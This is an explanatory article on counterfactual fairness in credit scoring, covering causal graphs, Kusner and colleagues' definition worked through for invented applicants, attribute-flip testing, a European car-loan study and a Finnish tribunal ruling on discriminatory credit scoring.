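# Counterfactual fairness in credit scoring: would the decision have been the same had the applicant belonged to another group?

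## Lending decisions, protected attributes and causal models

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging decisions about people, particularly decisions based on a statistical model. A decision meets the criterion if the person would have received the same one had they belonged to another demographic group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Lending is an obvious application because lenders use formulas to decide on huge numbers of consumer applications, the law forbids them to consider an applicant's race or sex, and the financial records used in the formulas still differ a great deal between groups.

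### How a credit score is made

The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a credit scoring system as one that assesses creditworthiness mechanically, from attributes of the applicant and the loan. Large retailers and finance companies began replacing loan officers' judgement with such systems in the late 1950s, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), and most of the largest US banks and card issuers had done the same by the end of the 1970s.

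Building a credit score starts with past loans whose outcomes the lender knows. Lenders call a loan in good standing a "good" and a default a "bad". Most borrowers pay, so the hard part is finding enough bads, and a traditional rule of thumb is to use at least 1,500. For each loan, the model builder also collects information the lender could have known beforehand, such as payment history and existing debt, and turns it into features. Card use, for instance, might be divided into balances above 90 percent of the limit, between 50 and 90 percent, and below 50 percent. A typical model keeps eight to fifteen features out of hundreds of possible ones.

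The usual statistical tool is logistic regression, which fits weights (the b's) to the past loans in the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the borrower repays and the x's are the features. The builder tests the model on loans that weren't used to fit it, then rescales the result to a convenient range, such as the 300 to 850 of FICO, the most widely used general score in the United States. The score helps predict who will repay. According to Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people who scored under 520, compared with fewer than 1 percent among people who scored 760 or above.

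A lender turns a credit score into a decision by setting a threshold, which it chooses according to the risk it will bear. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) write X for the features, Y = 1 for a borrower of the good type, and p(X) for the predicted probability that the borrower is of that type. The decision is favourable, written Ŷ = 1, when p(X) exceeds the threshold. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) cite a FICO score of 620 as a common threshold for prime loans. In their data from 2003, that score corresponded to an 18 percent rate of serious arrears on at least one account over the next 18 to 24 months, though the chance of default on any single new loan was closer to 2 percent.

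### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which a lender may not discriminate. US rules keep race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and marital status out of scoring systems and allow age only in restricted ways. Scores still differ by group. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit-bureau files to census and tax records for over 25 million people. It found that the average VantageScore 4.0, a competitor of the FICO score, was 719 for White, 670 for Hispanic and 621 for Black individuals in 2020.

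A model can respond to a protected attribute that is not among its inputs if another feature acts as a proxy, meaning that it carries information about the attribute. Postcode is the classic example. Redlining, the practice of refusing financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of color, can discriminate by race without any record of anyone's race. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) class it as discrimination by "redundant encoding", in which other data contain the same information as the deleted field. Their motivating case came from a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* article about a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups by browsing history, location and shopping habits. Capital One used a visitor's group to choose which credit card to show. Several harmless-looking features can also act as a proxy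 in combination, even if none does so alone. Hurlin and colleagues give the example of income, sector and employment history, which together can reveal an applicant's gender.

Past discrimination can also affect a model through its training data, even if the lender has no bad intent. A lender observes repayment only for loans it granted, so if its officers used to reject most applicants from one group, the model learns about that group from a few unrepresentative borrowers. The repayment data may also reflect discrimination outside the lender. If employers pass over qualified members of one group, those people earn less, miss more payments and are recorded as bad borrowers. A model trained on this data will correctly predict that similar applicants tend to miss payments, and the lender will reject them.

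Income explains only part of the gap in credit scores between groups. Bakker and colleagues trace the gap mainly to payments 90 or more days late in early adulthood, and they find that income and wealth account for at most 10 to 35 percent of the group differences in those late payments.

### Earlier definitions of fairness

Before 2017 researchers had already proposed several formal criteria. With A for the protected attribute, the main ones are these:

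- Fairness through unawareness leaves the protected attribute out of the model's inputs.
- Demographic parity asks for equal approval rates across groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).
- Equality of opportunity asks for equal approval rates among people who would repay: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).
- Individual fairness asks for similar treatment of similar individuals. Someone first has to supply a measure of how alike two applicants are for the purpose of the loan, and their chances of approval may then differ by no more than that measure allows.

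Fairness through unawareness, which leaves the protected attribute out of the model, fails when other variables act as proxies for it. Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, has two faults that Dwork and colleagues identified and Hardt and colleagues developed. A lender could choose carefully among applicants in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass, as long as the approval rates match. And if default rates differ between groups, parity rules out even a perfect predictor, which would approve exactly the applicants who will repay. Equality of opportunity always allows the perfect predictor, which Hardt and colleagues, who proposed the criterion, count as a strength. Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar applicants are, and Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying this measure is among the hardest parts of their scheme. They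 suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose one.

The group criteria also give conflicting results on real scores. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, Bakker and colleagues found that 61 percent of Black and 47 percent of White individuals fell seriously behind on payments within four years. By that test, the score understates the risk of Black borrowers. But when they compared people with the same later repayment record, gaps in the scores between groups remained, and an earlier version of *Credit Access in the United States* described the tests for bias as pointing in opposite directions. More data will not remove the conflict, because a score cannot, outside special cases, both correspond to the same risk in every group and produce errors at the same rate in every group. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) review the proofs of this in *What-is and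 How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*.

### Causal graphs and structural equations

A causal model adds something that the group criteria do without: a claim about what produces what. A causal graph draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no loops. The smallest useful graph for lending has three variables:

group → income → decision

The first arrow, from group to income, represents the assumption that group membership affects earnings, for example through hiring. The second, from income to decision, means that the lender considers income. There is no direct arrow from group to decision because this lender practises fairness through unawareness. Income is a mediator here, a variable through which the protected attribute affects the decision.

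A structural causal model replaces the arrows with equations, one for each variable that has causes in the graph. It also adds background variables, written U: unobserved factors that the protected attribute does not cause. Kusner and colleagues take this framework from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For an invented lender, with income X in thousands of dollars a year, let the equations be

X = 50 − 10A + U

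Ŷ = 1 if X ≥ 45, and 0 otherwise.

Half of the applicants belong to the disadvantaged group (A = 1) and half to the other group (A = 0). U stands for everything else that affects a person's income, and in both groups it takes the values −10, 0 and 10 equally often. Members of group 0 therefore earn 40, 50 or 60, and members of group 1 earn 30, 40 or 50. The lender approves two thirds of group 0 and one third of group 1.

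The equations separate observing a value from setting it. Anyone who observes an income of 60 can infer that the applicant belongs to group 0, since nobody in group 1 earns that much. Now imagine a programme that sets every applicant's income at 60. In the model this means striking out the income equation, writing X = 60 in its place and leaving the rest alone. Income no longer reveals anything about group, and half of the people who earn 60 belong to group 1. Pearl marks the difference with a "do":

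P(A = 1 | X = 60) = 0, but P(A = 1 | do(X = 60)) = 1/2.

Such a replacement is called an intervention. Its effects travel along the arrows, from income to the decision, and never back against them.

An analyst can set the group in the same way. Under do(A = 0), every applicant's income becomes 50 + U and the lender approves two thirds of them. Under do(A = 1), it approves one third. These rates equal those observed in the two groups because nothing in this graph causes both group and income. If the graph had such a common cause, the observed gap would combine that cause's effect with the effect of group. There is a separate dispute over what it could mean to set a person's race or sex outside the equations. The equations are also assumptions, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, even data from experiments.

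### The question of 2017

Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva all had ties to the Alan Turing Institute in London when they proposed counterfactual fairness. Lending was only one of the uses they had in mind. The trade magazine Research Live (2017) presented the project as a response to bias in crime prediction models, which learn only from crimes known to the police. Their paper begins by describing a broader problem: practitioners, lawmakers and judges had many formal definitions of fairness but little guidance on which one suited a given case, and some of the definitions could make discrimination worse.

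Their example of the last point is an insurer that prices by the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than others. An insurer that leaves race out and charges more for red cars therefore charges members of that race more for the same risk. Unawareness has introduced unfairness even though accident rates don't differ by race.

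Equality of opportunity has a different weakness, which is that it relies on Y. Hardt and colleagues held that a perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory, since it represents what actually happens. Kusner and colleagues disagreed, using a loan example. In their graph, a person's group affects whether they have a job, and having a job affects whether they default. Employment depends on the applicant's qualifications and on whether the employer is prejudiced. Two equally qualified people can then have different chances of default because one of them met a prejudiced employer. A model that predicts default perfectly satisfies equality of opportunity, but it carries the effects of that prejudice into the lending decision. Measuring accuracy cannot settle the disagreement, which is over whether a lender may treat a true forecast as a fair basis for refusal when injustice elsewhere helped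 to make it true.

Group statistics also cannot show which causal explanation of a score is correct, as Hardt and colleagues themselves proved. They described two hypothetical worlds. In one, the most accurate score adds a person's financial activity to a feature that stands in for group, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, repayment depends on wealth alone, wealth differs by group, and the most accurate score is wealth itself. With suitably chosen numbers, repayment, group and score have the same joint distribution in both worlds. Any test that uses only those three quantities must therefore pass both scores or fail both, even though the first marks people down for their group and the second does not use group at all. Hardt and colleagues accepted this limit, partly because outsiders often have only the score to work with, and partly to avoid causal assumptions about particular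 features. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, instead argued that any approach to fairness must account for causality.

A causal measure that averages over a population can miss what happens to individuals. Kusner and colleagues point out that a model might harm half of the population because of their group and favour the other half, with no average effect. Suppose a lender approves members of group 1 who live in town and members of group 0 who live in the country, and rejects everyone else. Half of each group lives in town, group has no influence on where people live, and everyone is equally likely to repay. Approval rates are then equal, so demographic parity holds. Equality of opportunity also holds, and setting everyone's group to 0 or to 1 leaves the overall approval rate at one half. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite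 decision in the other group. Unawareness would exclude this rule because it uses group directly, but it would not exclude a rule that used a good proxy for group to the same effect.

Kusner and colleagues asked their question about one person at a time, keeping the applicant's own U, changing the group, and letting income change with it. Comparing two applicants with the same file does not answer that question, because their U can differ. At the invented lender, an applicant from group 0 who earns 40 has U = −10, while an applicant from group 1 who earns 40 has U = 0. Their incomes match only because the second applicant's background, measured by U, offset the income lost through group membership.

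## The definition, worked through for one loan applicant

Kusner and colleagues state the criterion formally in their Definition 5. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, whatever an applicant's group a and other features x,

P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every value y and every other group a′. The symbols have these meanings:

- Ŷ is the output of the lender's model, which may be a score or a yes-or-no decision, and y is a value it could take.
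- A = a is the applicant's actual group, and X = x is the rest of the file, such as income and debt.
- U stands for the background variables.
- The subscript is the group that the analyst sets in the model. Ŷₐ′(U) is the output after the analyst replaces the equation for A with A = a′ and solves the other equations with the same U.
- The vertical bar means "given". After it come the facts that the lender has about the applicant.

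On the right-hand side, the facts after the bar, including the applicant's actual group a, are evidence about the applicant's U. The subscript then changes the group inside the model while keeping that evidence, which is why the applicant seems to be in two groups at once. On the left-hand side, the analyst sets the group to what it already is, so the result is the probability of the actual output, as Carey and Wu (2022) explain in *The Fairness Field Guide*.

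A prediction is counterfactually fair to an applicant if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to another group, "given what we know about them", as *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) puts it. If the prediction depends on unobserved variables, it is probabilistic.

Only the things that group membership does not cause stay the same. Carey and Wu mistakenly say in their prose summary that all other attributes stay equal. That describes an attribute flip, whereas their formula, like the original, lets income and debt change along with the group. The definition also sets no standard of accuracy, so a lender that refused everybody would satisfy it.

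### Computing Ana's counterfactual

In a fuller version of the example, the invented lender looks at income I, in thousands a year, and debt ratio D, the percentage of income spent on debt payments. As before, A = 1 for the disadvantaged group and A = 0 for the other.

I = 50 − 10A + U₁

D = 60 − 0.5I + 4A + U₂

S = 2I − D, with approval if S is 50 or more.

The first equation repeats the earlier one, in which membership of the disadvantaged group lowers a person's income by 10 thousand a year. In the second, each extra thousand of income lowers the debt ratio by half a point, and members of the disadvantaged group have a ratio 4 points higher than others on the same income, perhaps because they pay more for credit. U₁ and U₂ cover everything else that affects income and debt. The score S does not use A, so this lender practises fairness through unawareness.

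Ana belongs to the disadvantaged group, earns 42 and has a debt ratio of 41. Her score is 84 − 41 = 43, and the lender refuses her. To find out what would have happened had she belonged to the other group, the analyst follows three steps that Kusner and colleagues take from Pearl.

1. *Abduction* means inferring the background variables from the file. Solving the income equation gives U₁ = 42 − 50 + 10 = 2. Solving the debt equation gives U₂ = 41 − 60 + 21 − 4 = −2. Ana earns 2 thousand more than her group alone would predict, and her debt ratio is 2 points lower than her group and income would predict.
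2. *Action* means setting the attribute. The analyst writes A = 0 and leaves the other equations alone.
3. *Prediction* means recomputing everything downstream with Ana's own U₁ and U₂. Her income becomes 50 + 2 = 52, her debt ratio becomes 60 − 26 − 2 = 32, and her score becomes 104 − 32 = 72.

Had she belonged to the other group, her score would have been 72 instead of 43, and the lender would have approved her. The score is therefore counterfactually unfair to her. An attribute flip, which changes only her recorded group, would not have revealed this, because the formula for S does not contain A and her score would have stayed at 43.

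The third step has to follow the arrows of the graph, so it calculates Ana's new income before her new debt ratio. Using her old income would give a debt ratio of 37 instead of 32, and a score of 67 instead of 72.

Substituting the first two equations into the third shows where the difference comes from:

S = 65 − 29A + 2.5U₁ − U₂

Belonging to the disadvantaged group lowers any applicant's score by 29 points. Lower income accounts for 20 points directly and another 5 by raising the debt ratio. The remaining 4 arise because members of the group carry more debt than others with the same income. Under Definition 5, all 29 points are unfair. An analyst who considers one of these influences legitimate needs a path-specific version of the criterion.

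Abduction makes the answer specific to Ana. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains that an intervention uses the distribution of the background variables in the whole population, while a counterfactual uses their distribution given the individual's data. If U₁ and U₂ average zero, setting A = 0 for everybody gives an average score of 65. Ana's own score with A = 0 would be 72, because her file shows that she does better than average on both U₁ and U₂.

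All this depends on the equations. Silva (2024) notes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that an equation of this form assumes a single background term that stays the same whichever group the person belongs to.

### When the file leaves something open

Ana's file determines U₁ and U₂ exactly, because each equation has one unknown. Often the first step gives only a range or a probability distribution for these values. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), which uses the same three steps, allows for a set of background values compatible with the file.

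Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) work through such a case in *On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing*. In their example, a bank records each applicant's race and income, and approves applications partly at random, with a probability that can depend on both. The analyst can work out the background variable behind an applicant's income from race and income, but cannot recover the random draw behind the bank's decision, and so can only compare the probability of approval in the actual and counterfactual worlds. In their model the bank is fair if race has no direct effect on approval and incomes have the same distribution in both racial groups. Equal median incomes are not enough, because if incomes are more spread out in one group, a person who earns more than the median would earn a different amount in the other group and so have a different chance of approval.

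Kusner and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, which requires the two outputs themselves to be equal with probability one:

P(Ŷₐ(U) = Ŷₐ′(U) | X = x, A = a) = 1

The two versions give different results if a lender decides by lottery. Suppose it gives everyone a 50 percent chance and makes a separate draw in each world. The probabilities match, so Definition 5 holds, but the stricter version fails because half of the time the person would get the loan in one world and not in the other. Kusner and colleagues kept the looser version, partly because they doubted that such independent randomness is unfair. The choice makes no difference for an ordinary credit score, because each file produces exactly one score. The left-hand side of Definition 5 therefore assigns that score probability 1, and the right-hand side must do the same.

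### Lemma 1: which inputs are safe

Kusner and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that the protected attribute does not cause, directly or through other variables. The prediction can therefore use background variables, which qualify by definition, but not the protected attribute itself. This condition saves the work of checking every possible applicant.

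The proof follows the three steps. Take any applicant, with actual group a, and any other group a′. Abduction uses the same file on both sides of the definition, so it gives the same probabilities for U on both sides. Action changes only the equation for A. Let W be a variable that A does not cause. A appears neither in W's equation nor in the equation of any variable that affects W, since otherwise A would cause W. Solving the equations with a given value u of U therefore gives the same W in both worlds. The prediction is a function of such variables, so it is also the same in both worlds for each u. Since each u has the same probability on both sides, the two distributions of the prediction are identical.

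At Ana's lender, group membership affects both income and debt, which leaves only U₁ and U₂ as safe inputs. One fair score is

65 + 2.5U₁ − U₂

which gives Ana 72 whichever group she belongs to. But 36 + 2.5U₁ − U₂ is also fair, and gives her 43 in both. With the cut-off at 50, the lender would approve her under the first formula and refuse her under the second. Definition 5 accepts either, since it requires only that her score not depend on her group. Showing that the original score was unfair to Ana therefore does not establish that she should have had the loan. For that the lender also needs to know how U₁ and U₂ relate to repayment, which is a matter for training the model.

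Lemma 1 gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for counterfactual fairness. The lender cannot observe U₁ and U₂ and has to calculate them from income, debt and group. In terms of those three variables, the first fair score is S + 29A, and the lemma covers none of its inputs. The score is still fair because the 29 points added for A = 1 exactly offset the points that group membership takes away through income and debt. Kusner and colleagues point out that such effects do not cancel in general, so they treat the lemma as the most straightforward way to build a fair predictor.

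The lemma can also permit too much. Suppose race is protected and the graph includes the race of the applicant's mother. The mother's race is a cause of the applicant's race, not an effect, so the lemma allows the lender to use it. Kusner and colleagues accept that this looks wrong but blame the list of protected attributes rather than the definition. They argue that if race is on the list, the mother's race should be too.

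### One person in two groups, or two people with one file

Ben belongs to group 0 and has the same income and debt ratio as Ana. Abduction gives him different background values from hers, U₁ = 42 − 50 = −8 and U₂ = 41 − 60 + 21 = 2. He earns 8 thousand less than the model would predict from his group alone.

| | Ana, actual (A = 1) | Ana, if A = 0 | Ben, actual (A = 0) | Ben, if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
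| Income | 42 | 52 | 42 | 32 |
| Debt ratio | 41 | 32 | 41 | 50 |
| Score | 43 | 72 | 43 | 14 |
| Decision | refuse | approve | refuse | refuse |

Ana's score of 43 would change by 29 points if she belonged to the other group. Comparing her with Ben doesn't reveal this gap, because he also scores 43. The fair score, 65 + 2.5U₁ − U₂, removes the gap. It gives Ana 72 and Ben 43 whichever group they belong to, as the definition requires, but two people with identical files now get different scores.

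Kusner and colleagues make the point with a minimal model, X = A + U, and a prediction Ŷ = λU, where λ is any number other than zero. Take two people who both have X = x, one from group a and one from group a′. Their background values are x − a and x − a′, so their predictions differ by

λ(x − a) − λ(x − a′) = λ(a′ − a)

which is not zero. (The paper prints this difference with the sign reversed.) For one person moved from group a to group a′, U stays the same and the difference is λU − λU = 0. The same prediction depends on group in a comparison between people and does not depend on it in a comparison within a person.

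Chen and colleagues use an admissions example to explain the intuition behind preferring the second comparison. A girl and a boy both score 85 on an admissions test, but the girl would have scored 95 if her family had given her the schooling it gave its sons. Chen and colleagues conclude that she should have the better chance of admission. People who think equal scores deserve equal treatment will disagree.

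The choice of comparison can greatly change an audit's findings. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) simulated 5,000 loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. Their equations lower a woman's salary by 15,000 dollars on average, and lower her bank balance both through the reduced salary and through a direct penalty. The bank's model uses only salary and balance. For each woman, they compared the refusal rate of the 15 women most similar to her with that of 15 men. They flagged 55 women as possible victims of discrimination when the men resembled the woman as she was, and 288 when the men resembled her counterfactual self, with the higher salary and balance. They also applied the test in Definition 5, which compares each woman's decision directly with her own counterfactual decision, and found 376 women whom the bank refused but would have approved as men.

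These counts come from data in which the researchers built in the disadvantage and knew the true equations. They show how much a comparison of similar files can miss if the causal model is right, but not how often real banks discriminate.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

A weaker causal test compares the approval rate if everyone belonged to one group with the rate if everyone belonged to the other. Carey and Wu call this total causal fairness. Every counterfactually fair decision passes the test, because if no individual's chance of approval changes, the average cannot change either. But a decision can pass without being counterfactually fair, as the earlier example of town and country applicants showed.

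The lender in that example used group directly, but a rule that uses only income can have the same effect. In the model X = A + U, let U be 0 for half of each group and 1 for the other half, so that X is 0 or 1 in group 0 and 1 or 2 in group 1. Suppose X is income, and a subsidised loan has a minimum and a maximum income, so that only people with X = 1 qualify. If everyone were in group 0, the people with U = 1 would qualify, and if everyone were in group 1, the people with U = 0 would. The approval rate is one half in both cases, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group.

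A lender might reply that its own zero average hides nothing of this sort. Kusner and colleagues answer that the lender is then already making a claim about what would have happened to individuals, and that it is better to state the counterfactual assumptions openly.

### Testing the score or the decision

Definition 5 can be applied to either the score or the decision, depending on which the analyst takes Ŷ to be. Ana's lender fails both tests, because her score and the lender's decision would both change. For some other applicants, the two tests disagree. Every member of the disadvantaged group would score 29 points more in the other group, so the score is unfair to all of them. The decision would change only for those who now score at least 21 and less than 50. The lender would refuse those below 21 and approve those at 50 or above in either group.

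A fair score guarantees fair decisions if the lender uses the same cut-off for both groups. The decision then depends only on the score, so if the score has the same distribution in both worlds, the decision does too, wherever the lender puts the cut-off. A fair decision does not guarantee a fair score, because the same score could produce unfair decisions at a different cut-off.

The guarantee holds because Definition 5 requires equal probabilities for every value y. Equal averages would not be enough. Suppose everyone would score 50 in one group, but in the other group half would score 40 and half would score 60. The average is 50 in both, but a cut-off of 50 approves everyone in the first group and only half in the second. Plecko and Bareinboim warn about this problem with average effects in *Mind the Gap* (2024), and also show how a cut-off can magnify a small gap. In their hiring example,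 women have a 49 percent chance of being hired and men a 51 percent chance. If the employer automates the process and hires everyone whose predicted chance is at least 50 percent, it will hire all the men and none of the women. *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph* (2018) derives a condition on a ranking that keeps such average effects within a chosen tolerance at any cut-off.

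Distance from the cut-off therefore matters a great deal to the decision test. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, reports both the shift in score and whether the outcome flips for each decision. The audit resets protected attributes and close proxies to the favoured group's values and leaves the other features unchanged, so it does not compute a full counterfactual, but the distinction between score and outcome still applies. On census data, Barach first tried to identify the flipped decisions by the share of a person's score that came from protected features. This scored 0.265, where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Someone far below the cut-off can get a large share of their score from protected features and still be refused either way. Using the size of the counterfactual shift instead scored 0.963.

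The decision test misses differences in score that don't change the decision. In one of Alvarez and Ruggieri's examples, a bank adds an applicant's salary to five times the account balance and approves totals above 225,000. A woman who earns 35,000 has a total of a little over 70,000. If she were a man, her total would have been 120,056. The bank would refuse her in both cases, so its decision is counterfactually fair to her, even though being a woman lowered her total by about 50,000.

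Alvarez and Ruggieri are more concerned about borderline cases, in which the bank refuses both the woman and her male counterfactual but approves most of the men who closely resemble that counterfactual. They propose counting these neighbours as well, which raises the number of flagged women from 376 to 420 when each group has 15 neighbours. In each of the five additional cases they list, the bank approved every man in the comparison group, including the woman's counterfactual. It must have approved the woman too, because a refusal would have put her among the 376, so none of the five is a borderline refusal. The neighbour method measures how the bank treats people like the applicant, which is useful evidence of a pattern, but it does not show that her group changed her own result.

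The test a lender needs depends on how it uses the score. If the score only determines whether applicants are approved, the decision test covers the outcome they experience. But many lenders also use scores to set interest rates and credit limits. At Ana's lender, an applicant from the disadvantaged group who scores 55 would have scored 84 in the other group. The lender would approve the loan at either score, but if it also set interest rates by score, the applicant would pay more at 55, and only a test of the score would reveal the difference.

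## The simplest test: changing only the protected field

An attribute flip changes the protected attribute in an applicant's file, or a direct signal of it such as a name, and leaves every other input unchanged. The test requires no causal graph and no access to the model's internals. Anyone who can submit both versions of the application can run it, including a regulator or a journalist.

### How to run a flip

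1. Take an applicant's file, run the model and record the score and the decision.
2. Change the protected attribute from a to another group a′. Leave income, debt, address and everything else alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered file. If the model's output varies from run to run, as a language model's often does, run both versions many times.
4. Compare the results, then repeat with many different files. A lender that used sex only for applicants under 25 would pass on the file of every older applicant.

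Suppose the model computes its output from the applicant's file X and recorded group A, so that Ŷ = f(X, A). The flip compares f(x, a) with f(x, a′). The full counterfactual compares f(x, a) with f(x′, a′), where x′ is the file the same person would have had in the other group. The two tests agree if the protected attribute causes none of the other inputs, because x′ then equals x.

If a model fails the flip test, it uses the protected field, since nothing else in the file changed. This is useful to know about a score bought from a vendor or a neural network whose formula nobody can read. A pass shows only that the field made no difference for the files tested. Any lender that practises fairness through unawareness will pass, as Ana's does, whatever proxies it uses. For such a lender, the test only confirms that the field is missing.

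The flip can also fail a score that is counterfactually fair. One fair score for Ana's lender was S + 29A, which gives her 72. Changing only her recorded group to 0 lowers it to 43. The flip therefore shows a 29-point bias in this score and none in the lender's original score, but under Definition 5 this score is fair and the original is not. The results differ because the altered file describes Ben, who has Ana's income and debt ratio but different background values, rather than Ana in the other group.

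### The red-car example in numbers

Invented numbers show how the insurer in Kusner and colleagues' car-colour example creates unfairness by leaving out group. Let A, the driver's group, be 0 or 1, let U be 0 for a cautious driver and 1 for an aggressive one, and let all four combinations be equally common. Let X = A + U measure how red the car is, and let Y = 100U be the extra claims the driver costs the insurer. The insurer can't observe U. A least-squares regression of Y on X alone gives a surcharge of 50X, while a regression on both X and A gives 100X − 100A.

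| Driver | Redness of car | Extra claims | Surcharge without A | Surcharge with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 1, cautious | 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Group 0, aggressive | 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Group 1, aggressive | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without A in the formula, the insurer can't distinguish a cautious driver in group 1 from an aggressive driver in group 0, because their cars are equally red, so it charges both 50. Members of group 1 therefore pay 50 more than equally careful members of group 0, although the groups cost the same to insure. Adding A lets the insurer work out how much of the car's redness comes from group, discount it, and charge everyone exactly what they cost to insure.

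Kusner and colleagues prove the general result for linear equations. If X = αA + βU and Y = γU, the regression on both variables gives X the weight γ/β and A the weight −αγ/β. When we substitute the equation for X, the group terms cancel and leave γU, so the prediction is counterfactually fair. Yet the unfair formula passes the flip test and the fair one fails it, because changing A while keeping the car the same changes the fair formula's surcharge by 100.

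Lenders can't simply copy this remedy, because the cancellation depends on a car's colour having no effect on accidents, whereas income does affect whether people repay. If X affects Y, so that Y = γU + θX, the regression on X and A reproduces Y exactly, including the part θαA that group contributes through X. Adding the protected attribute to a default model therefore doesn't make the model fair when group affects repayment.

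Dropping the attribute doesn't always make a model less fair, either. Kusner and colleagues compared two models of first-year grades, fitted to data on 21,790 US law students, one with race and sex as inputs and one without. Under their assumed causal model, both models' predictions changed when the researchers changed a student's race and recomputed its effects, but the model without race and sex came closer to being fair. Whether dropping the attribute helps or hurts depends on the causal structure, which can't be tested by changing only the protected field.

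### Women's loans when a bank leaves out sex

Data on car loans show how unawareness can affect borrowers. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, analysed 79,386 car loans that a major European bank issued between 2003 and 2009, about 27 percent of them to women. A loan counted as bad if the borrower missed two monthly payments in a row. By that definition, 1.30 percent of women's loans and 1.82 percent of men's were bad.

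Andreeva and Matuszyk fitted two logistic regressions on the same eleven features, one with sex added and one without. In the model with sex, a woman's predicted odds of default were about 37 percent lower than those of a man with the same other features. Removing sex made no real difference to accuracy. On loans held back for testing, each model had about an 89 percent chance of ranking a randomly chosen bad loan as riskier than a randomly chosen good one.

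It did change who would get credit. Andreeva and Matuszyk looked at unmarried borrowers, because in married couples the husband often applies for both. They supposed that the bank turned down the riskiest 60 percent:

| | Women refused | Men refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sex left out | 54% | 65% |
| Sex included | 45% | 71% |

The bank would lose no accuracy by leaving out sex, but unmarried women's acceptance rate would fall from 55 to 46 percent.

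The fitted weights help explain the loss. Being single instead of married raised the log-odds of default by 1.69 in a model fitted only to men, and by 0.83 in one fitted only to women. The joint model without sex used 1.46, close to the men's figure because most of the borrowers were men. The joint model with sex penalised single people about as heavily, but lowered the log-odds by 0.46 for every woman. Without that reduction, single women received a penalty better suited to single men.

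Some of the information about sex returned through proxies. When sex was left out, the deduction for working in a typically female occupation grew from 0.51 to 0.61. Andreeva and Matuszyk then removed marital status, income and occupation, the features most directly associated with sex. Accuracy on the test loans fell from 0.890 to 0.881, a small but statistically significant drop. A lender that tries to remove every proxy therefore loses some accuracy, and may have to give up features as basic as income.

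These results don't establish that the model with sex is fairer. It fails the flip test because it scores a man lower than a woman whose other details are the same. Whether it would pass the full counterfactual test depends on how sex affects income, occupation and marital status, and Andreeva and Matuszyk did not build a causal model of default. Their data also contain only loans that the bank granted. If the bank had held women to a stricter standard, the women in the data would be less likely to default than women applicants in general. In a statement published in Finextra's *Gendered credit scoring increases women's chance of credit acceptance*, Andreeva warned against extending the result to other protected groups or credit products.

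### Svea Ekonomi and the man who should have spoken Swedish

While the car-loan study looks at women who lose when a lender ignores sex, a Finnish tribunal dealt with a man who lost because a lender used it. In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated rural area, tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him that it did not have to justify its decision. It later explained that it had relied on a scoring service's statistical credit rating.

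Svea Ekonomi had used three inputs: its own customer records, a register of payment defaults, and a score from the outside service. The man had no defaults in either set of records. The service scored him on factors such as his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue. It took population data on how common poor credit records were in each group and awarded points accordingly:

- Men received fewer points than women, because men default more often.
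- Finnish speakers received fewer points than Swedish speakers.
- His relative youth counted against him.
- So did his rural address, compared with an address in a more urban area.

Svea Ekonomi didn't look into his income or financial situation, and the application didn't ask about them.

The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year before taking the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The tribunal found that the man would have met the company's criteria if either his sex or his mother tongue alone had been different, that is, if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. It also objected that a person's ability to pay cannot be deduced from where they live, even with statistical methods. That claim is statistically doubtful, since default rates can differ between places, but the findings on sex and language don't depend on it.

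The tribunal prohibited the practice in decision no. 216/2017 of 21 March 2018. It classed the practice as direct multiple discrimination, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021) by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. It also set a fine of 100,000 euros, which the company would owe only if it failed to change its practice within six months.

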